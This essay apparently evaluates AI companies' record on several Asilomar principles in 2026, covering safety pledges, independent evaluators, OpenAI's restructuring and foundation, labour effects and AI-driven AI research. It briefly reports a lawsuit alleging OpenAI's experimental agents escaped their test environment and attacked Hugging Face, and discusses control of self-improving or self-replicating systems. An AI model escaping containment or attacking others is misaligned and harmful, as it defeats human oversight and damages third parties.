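Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the idea to AI companies and identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: developers trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and lose heavily if everyone cheats.

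In a hypothetical example, two developers can each finish their safety tests or skip them. If both finish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both skip, each gets 1. If only one skips, it launches first and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Each developer therefore does better by skipping, whether the other finishes (4 instead of 3) or skips (1 instead of 0). Trust doesn't help, because a developer who is certain that the other will finish has just as much reason to skip.

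Now suppose that lawsuits or lost customers reduce the payoff for skipping alone from 4 to 2. Let *p* be the probability that the other developer finishes its tests. Finishing is worth 3*p* on average, and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Finishing is better when *p* is above one half, so the best choice now depends on how much each developer trusts the other to finish. Outside inspection can help by making cheating riskier and by giving each developer a reason to believe that the other is not cheating.

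### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026) reported that the new version dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

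The company argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

This challenges how the principle's supporters thought about corner-cutting in 2017. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that it was "really just an act of selfishness", and that the only reason to race at the expense of safety was the expectation of getting most of the benefits oneself. But a developer may sincerely believe that its competitors are more dangerous and race to keep them from winning. Greene's explanation leaves out this case, which may be more important in practice because people who think they are protecting the public have less reason to feel ashamed of cutting corners.

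The weakness of Anthropic's argument is that every developer can use it. Each one thinks of itself as the careful one, and if all of them refuse to pause while someone else is close behind, nobody pauses. The exception also applies in close races, which principle 5 was meant to address. Companies will be most tempted to use it then, because they can't pause without risking falling behind.

Anthropic at least stated the condition openly. A company that left an absolute promise in its written policy while intending to break it under pressure would look better on the strict reading, but it would give the public less warning.

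### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

Musk, unlike Amodei, is a confirmed signatory of the Asilomar Principles. In March 2023 he also signed FLI's pause letter. Nevada business records show that his AI company, X.AI, was incorporated on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company publicly in July.

A cynical interpretation is that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. A more charitable one is that he wanted a pause, doubted it would happen, and prepared to compete. He could also have complied with the letter while registering a company and recruiting staff, because the letter asked for a pause in training large models. His remark in 2017 that competitors would "crush" a company that did not race fits the second interpretation at least as well as the first.

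Neither interpretation shows that xAI cut corners. The episode mostly shows that a signature is weak evidence of what the signer will do if the others don't stop.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most serious accusation of corner-cutting against a signatory's company came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of experimental models, some of which had attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quoted him blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

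The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

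OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesperson, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has tested the allegations. Removing some safeguards for an experiment is normal, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did it in their joint tests of 2025. The state would show corner-cutting if it proved that the test environment and monitoring were not good enough to make up for the missing safeguards, and that OpenAI knew this. For the case to count fully against principle 5, the state would also have to connect the corner-cutting to competitors, because "growth" could mean many things besides a race with Anthropic or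 Google.

### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, employees of the companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to help with tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask their employers to slow down first. This fits the collective action problem, because a tool that applied to all of them would remove each company's fear of being the only one to stop.

In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei had dropped an unconditional promise to pause seven months earlier, but the two positions are compatible. Both times he thought it was a mistake to stop alone, and in September he proposed that companies coordinate instead.

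ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post contained no commitment. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and gave his own company's delay of a model as an example of caution. If Meta did delay a model to make it safer, it served the purpose of principle 5 on the broad reading, but without the cooperation that the principle's wording requires.

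Altman gave the most specific response of the signatories. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and outsiders could check within a few months whether they had received it.

### Did the evaluators get in?

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In early negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same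 time.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it only redacted confidential information and did not seek approval over full reports.

Anthropic also made a strange first choice of evaluator, Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

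The arrangement with METR was much stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, choosing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
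|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees with office space and company hardware | Varies; Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | The internal messaging system, Slack, and anything outside the agreed task |
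| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | At Apollo, a list of approved employees; others only after OpenAI has been told |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

The details about Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Those about OpenAI come mostly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the assessors' announcements, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

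Anthropic had therefore largely kept its promise by December, at least with one evaluator. METR had enough access to finish an assessment within weeks. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

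Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a good reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI would intensify the race. But Anthropic would also lose its advantage, and an outsider can't tell whether it made a particular redaction to slow the race or to protect its lead. That makes the redactions hard to judge against principle 5. The philosopher Susan Schneider had warned Conn in 2017 about companies and countries with "a stake in secrecy".

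Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave.

OpenAI had outside assessors by December, but they did not have the same kind of access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

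Some of the remaining limits matter more than the missing Slack account. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot tell the public about its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment for its first task, but OpenAI limited the study to misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

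Mowshowitz welcomed the projects and thought the four organisations were good choices. His main complaint was that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for principle 5, because an evaluator who studies only the models will not find out whether managers shortened a test.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. OpenAI plausibly kept the accord's promise of independent assessment, but it had not kept Altman's stricter pledge.

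### Trust and money

Principle 4 is that AI researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. That culture came into question in October, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quoted Balesni's claim that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed the account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

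Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. But Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, it will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. OpenAI's record on principle 4 is therefore mixed. It published its findings about a competitor's models and accepted findings about its own, but some of the researchers closest to this work no longer trust it.

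Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. The Los Angeles Times cited a report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's $200 million is about 0.1% of that half. The comparison is rough, because $1 billion is a minimum and investors' money pays for several years of work. The principle sets no minimum, so almost any safety budget satisfies it as written, and it adds little to the case for or against the companies.

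### Does competition law get in the way?

Companies could object that the law forbids the cooperation described in principle 5. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement among the leading AI developers to release models more slowly could look like a cartel limiting supply. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

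The objection is serious for coordination on pace, the second step in Amodei's plan, and it helps explain why "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to the government. It applies much less to the cooperation that principle 5 most plainly requires. Developers can test each other's models, report dangerous failures and write common standards without agreeing on prices or launch dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to something close to reporting dangerous failures.

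Competition law does not stop a company from finishing its tests, keeping its safeguards or giving an evaluator a Slack account. It is a valid excuse for the lack of a joint slowdown, but not for OpenAI's decision to add an exception to its framework for when competitors are careless, because OpenAI made that decision alone.

### The verdict on principle 5

On the strict reading, the signatories' companies partly kept principle 5. OpenAI's joint tests with Anthropic were active cooperation on safety, as was the agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which also includes Google. But the cooperation was occasional. The joint tests covered models already on sale and produced no common standard that could delay a launch. There is too little evidence of cooperation by xAI to count in its favour.

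On the broad reading, the companies broke this principle, though this is a closer call. The principle was meant to stop competition from lowering safety standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both led by signatories, voluntarily wrote into their frameworks that weaker safeguards at other companies could justify weakening their own. Anthropic did the same, which suggests that the pressure comes from the industry as a whole and that signing the principles made little difference to how a company responded.

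There are two reasons to doubt this verdict. First, a clause that permits weaker safeguards does not prove that a company has used it. Second, OpenAI has held back a model even though doing so put it at some disadvantage. According to Reuters, it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. If OpenAI had done this regularly, and its framework had no exception, "partly kept" would be the fairer verdict on the broad reading too.

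## Have the benefits and the wealth been widely shared?

Principle 14 is about how many people benefit from AI, and principle 15 is about who shares in the prosperity it creates. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a student may use ChatGPT every day for free but own no part of OpenAI, whose early employees may get rich from the product.

### Who can use AI

In early 2026, OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly 94% of users paid nothing. CTV News reported that later in the year OpenAI announced more than one billion "active users". The two figures may not be comparable, since an active user might not use a product every week.

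User counts also exclude people who benefit indirectly. Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads, and the European Bioinformatics Institute run a free database of more than 200 million protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold system. A patient might one day take a drug that a chemist designed with the help of that database, without having heard of it. Some signatories' companies have also given models away. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, while LeCun worked there, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025.

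Access is still uneven. One billion people is about an eighth of the world's population, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Free users get lower limits than subscribers. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) says that OpenAI has added a cheaper $8 tier and introduced ads, which it reportedly expects to be its largest source of revenue by 2030. Eight dollars a month is still a serious expense for many people around the world.

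Whether a restriction on access counts against principle 14 depends on the reason for it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, it reduced access for a reason the principles' drafters would have accepted. AlphaFold 3 is a harder case. Google DeepMind described the system in 2024 without releasing its code, and when it released the code six months later, it prohibited commercial use. Google's parent company also owns a drug-discovery business that uses the technology, so the restriction at least partly protected a commercial interest.

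Free access is also expensive to provide. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cited a report by The Information that OpenAI would spend $45 billion more than it took in that year, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about $45 per active user. Much of this money goes into training new models rather than subsidizing users, but for now investors are paying for part of what the public receives. This may not last, because those investors expect to get their money back.

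### How OpenAI acquired shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so it had donors but no owners. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and the non-profit kept control. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times for first-round investors and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

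OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock with no limit on returns.

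The foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. But the two boards have mostly the same members, including Altman. At the time of the conversion, only one foundation director, Zico Kolter, had no vote on the company's board, and OpenAI promised to add a second such director within a year. This overlap makes the foundation unlikely to overrule the company often. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other charities had raised concerns about the foundation's independence and accountability.

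### What the cap was worth

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million, and without a cap the stake would have paid out $3 billion. Under the 2019 rules, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received the other $2 billion. Under the present rules, the investor keeps all $3 billion. In exchange, the foundation owns a share of the company from the first dollar, rather than only after investors have reached their caps.

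Whether this was a good trade for the foundation depends on how much the company ends up being worth. In a simplified case, investors put in $1 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and only they and the non-profit have a claim on the company. The investors then receive the first $100 billion.

| Total value of the company | Non-profit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
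|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In general, if investors put in *I* and their returns were capped at *m* times that amount, the non-profit would have received *V* − *mI* from a company worth *V* (or nothing, if *V* is smaller than *mI*). It now has a stake worth 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* = *mI*/0.74, and the cap would have been better for the non-profit at any higher value.

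However, OpenAI raised much more than $1 billion, which makes the cap less generous than it looks. Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom* put the total at more than $180 billion by June 2026. About $122 billion of that arrived in March 2026, after the conversion, leaving roughly $58 billion. If that $58 billion had an average cap of 10 (an illustrative number), investors would have been entitled to the first $580 billion, and the break-even value would be about $784 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the cap would have left the non-profit $272 billion, compared with $222 billion from a 26% stake. The foundation's stake is probably below 26% by now, because selling new shares dilutes existing ones.

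At today's valuation, the foundation may not have lost much. But it gave up most of the gain in the extreme case where AI creates more wealth for its owners than any company ever has, which is when Principle 15 matters most. At a valuation of $10 trillion, the same assumptions give the foundation $9.4 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from its stake.

OpenAI partly made up for this with a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year. *Our structure* does not give the number of shares, so outsiders can't calculate how much the warrant makes up for in the extreme case.

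OpenAI's main argument for the conversion is that the new structure lets it raise capital. There is some evidence for this, since SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. A profit cap is worth nothing to the public if the company can't afford to build anything. But OpenAI had already raised a great deal of money with the cap in place, and it is hard to know whether slightly more patient investors would have accepted a higher cap instead of none.

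### What the foundation has given away

The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, mostly in OpenAI shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

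Its giving has since grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta had recommended that OpenAI significantly increase the non-profit's resources. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, then spoke of $1 billion for 2026. Inside Philanthropy (2026) says this covers disease research, jobs, community programs and resilience to AI. A Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, reports that by early December the foundation had approved that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

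One billion dollars is only 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The rule does not apply to it because it counts as a public charity. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Aprill explains and defends that status as a matter of current law.

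The foundation has a reasonable excuse for its slow start, because it had almost no money until October 2025 and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. A stock market listing would remove the difficulty of selling, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. A charity that only holds shares benefits hardly anyone, so if the foundation still gives away less than 1% a year once OpenAI is listed, the case that it shares OpenAI's prosperity broadly will be much weaker.

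### Musk's lawsuit and Musk's own company

Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this money would have gone to OpenAI's own foundation. A victory could have roughly doubled the charity's assets.

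OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a non-profit and argued that Musk's donations came without conditions. Its lawyers also pointed out that he sued only after founding a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, the trial's nine-person advisory jury decided after about two hours that Musk had filed too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The result is therefore not evidence either way about whether OpenAI's conversion was proper. Musk's lawyer has said he plans to appeal.

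Musk's record at xAI weakens his position as a defender of the public's share. He founded the company in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, a few months before he filed his suit. Benefit-corporation status requires directors to consider the public's interests but not to pay the public anything, so the change probably cost the public little money, but it removed xAI's only formal commitment to a wider benefit. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026.

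Musk also gives money away through a foundation with assets of around $16 billion. It donated almost $400 million in 2025, but more than three quarters went to another non-profit he set up to run a school in Texas, according to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026). Smaller grants, including $9.4 million for a hospital charity, went to Memphis, where xAI has a large data centre.

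### Promising a windfall in advance

OpenAI's cap resembles a more general proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. AI companies would make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extreme, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The share donated would rise with the profits.

The proposal is clever because companies would make the promise before any windfall arrives. A company that thinks a windfall is unlikely gives up very little by promising to share it, and may gain goodwill from the public and its own staff. Once the windfall has arrived, the same promise would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and shareholders would fight it. One weakness is that a company could move its profits to a subsidiary that never made the promise. Another is that it could persuade everyone with a right to enforce the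 clause to let it change the terms, and OpenAI's cap lasted only six years.

No signatory's company is known to have adopted the clause in this form. OpenAI's cap was stricter in one respect, since the non-profit would have received everything above it rather than a percentage. The warrant that replaced the cap is a weaker version of the same idea, as it also pays the public more if the company does extraordinarily well. Google, Microsoft and Meta are ordinary companies and have nothing comparable.

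The closest recent equivalent comes from Anthropic, which is not led by a confirmed signatory. In October 2026 it announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at its May valuation of $965 billion. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund could receive another 2% for every 50% by which Anthropic's value rises above an undisclosed baseline.

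How generous this is depends on what "every 50%" means. If the company's value grows tenfold and each step compounds on the last, there are five steps and the fund ends up with 15% of the shares. If each step is half of the original baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund ends up with 41%. Either way, Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the board can decide not to add the extra shares. A windfall clause is meant to take that choice away from the company.

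Anthropic's fund might make direct payments to particular groups of people, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Such payments would come closer to sharing prosperity than most philanthropy does, because recipients could decide how to spend the money. Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to serve public purposes through the fund, the founders' pledges to donate 80% of their wealth, and a scheme that matches employees' gifts. This is somewhat less than the OpenAI Foundation's original 26% stake in OpenAI.

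None of these companies has made profits on the scale that O'Keefe and his co-authors had in mind. One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, while OpenAI reportedly expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027 and a large loss. Most of the prosperity so far is in the value of shares, which could fall.

### Jobs and pay

Most people will never own AI shares or receive a grant, so AI will affect their prosperity mainly through their work. The best-known evidence comes from payroll records for millions of American workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises what these records show up to June 2026.

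Researchers found no sign that AI is causing job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

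Some of the evidence suggests that AI caused the gap. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap also remains after excluding technology companies and accounting for rising interest rates. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data.

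Other studies reach different conclusions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research that found similar declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so it can't have caused any decline that began earlier. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark, even in exposed occupations. Their data cover an earlier period, and Denmark's labor market differs from America's. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes research in this field as still at an early stage.

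The payroll study found that companies were adjusting employment rather than base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employees of AI companies have become rich through shares. A study of base pay alone would therefore miss much of the inequality that worried Bengio.

The evidence so far fits neither a general loss of prosperity nor a general gain. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to find a first job, and nobody knows whether older workers will also have more trouble finding work.

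### The verdicts on principles 14 and 15

Defenders of the companies can argue that access matters much more than ownership. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that consumers received most of the rest through lower prices and better products. If AI follows this pattern, a billion people with a cheap and useful tool have gained far more than OpenAI's shareholders, and sharing the company's profits as well would add only a little.

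This argument is strong for today's chatbots, because heavy competition keeps prices low, but it is weaker for the future the principles were written for. Nordhaus studied technologies that left most people with a job and a wage, so they could afford the cheaper products. If AI came to do most work, a free chatbot would not replace a lost income, and people who owned no shares would depend on whatever the owners or the government chose to give them. Users also have no say in a company's prices, and the company can withdraw the free service at any time.

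Principle 14 cannot be tested on the strict reading, because no one can know how many people AI could have benefited. On the broad reading, the signatories' companies kept it. They made useful systems available to an enormous number of people free or nearly free, and most of the limits are defensible on grounds of cost or safety. AlphaFold 3 is an exception, but not one serious enough to change this conclusion.

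Principle 15 is also untestable on the strict reading, because it doesn't specify who should do the sharing, and "broadly" could describe a charity that holds a quarter of one company or a payment to every person on Earth. On the broad reading, the companies partly kept it. OpenAI placed more wealth in a charity than any American company before it, and the foundation has begun to spend some of it. But OpenAI also abolished the rule that would have sent most of an extreme fortune to the public, xAI dropped its formal commitment to the public, and Google never made one. The verdict on OpenAI could improve if the foundation spends on a scale that fits its assets, but it would move towards "broken" if a stock market listing makes insiders rich while grants stay below 1%.

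## Is AI that improves AI kept under strict safety and control measures?

If AI took over the research that improves AI, its owners could have far more wealth to share, but they could also have much less time to notice mistakes. Principle 22 addresses this possibility by requiring "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

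The danger is how fast this loop could run. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explained in 2025 that a company whose AI system could do a top researcher's work could run thousands of copies at once. One estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, is that progress could become two to 20 times faster. People would then have much less time to test each model before it helped build its successor. OpenAI warned in its 2023 Preparedness Framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

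### Which systems the principle covers

OpenAI can't rely for long on the argument that a model designed to help programmers isn't a self-improving system, even if a company uses it to build a better one. The principle's wording supports this argument, because "designed" refers to what the builder intended. But in *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision and enable "iterative improvements". OpenAI also described its current agents' work as part of "our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

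The words "could lead to" broaden the principle. It applies to a system that might speed up research, even if nobody has shown that it already has, and it sets no minimum probability.

Self-replication is harder to define. OpenAI's agents already launch other agents to do parts of their work, which is a kind of replication. But OpenAI decides how much computing power they get, so their number can't grow without limit. People who worry about self-replication usually mean a system that copies itself to other machines without permission.

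The principle also does not specify who decides whether a measure is "strict", and so far each company has decided for itself. A reasonable test is whether the measure can stop work the company wants to continue, and whether anyone outside the company can check that it did.

### How much of the research AI does

In 2017, GeekWire wrote that principles 22 and 23 sounded like they could inspire science-fiction plots. By 2026, companies were publishing measurements of how close they were to AI that recursively improves itself, which principle 22 covers.

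OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI calculates this figure from running time, so an agent's unproductive hours count as much as its productive ones. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

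Anthropic reported in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In June the company had reported that Claude made the training code for a small model about 52 times faster, while an experienced researcher made it about four times faster in a few hours. But according to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report, Anthropic said that Claude was worse at abstract requests than at tasks with a goal that a person had already set, and saw this as the main barrier to a system that could build its successor alone.

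Google and xAI are not known to have published comparable measurements. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The remark is weak evidence because Kilpatrick didn't say what the signs were.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

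The best evidence about the effect of all this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

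METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. As Rodriguez summarises the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

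Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher estimate, reporting in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the two figures can both be right. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 of the original time, or about 54%, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole project would only go twice as fast. Whether the loop speeds up sharply therefore depends largely on the work that AI can't yet do well, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

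METR's estimate calls for caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. NDTV cites a Princeton-led study in which AI agents could do engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas.

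Estimates of the pace changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | Source | Pace compared with the earlier trend | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 times | Threshold not reached |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | No sustained doubling |
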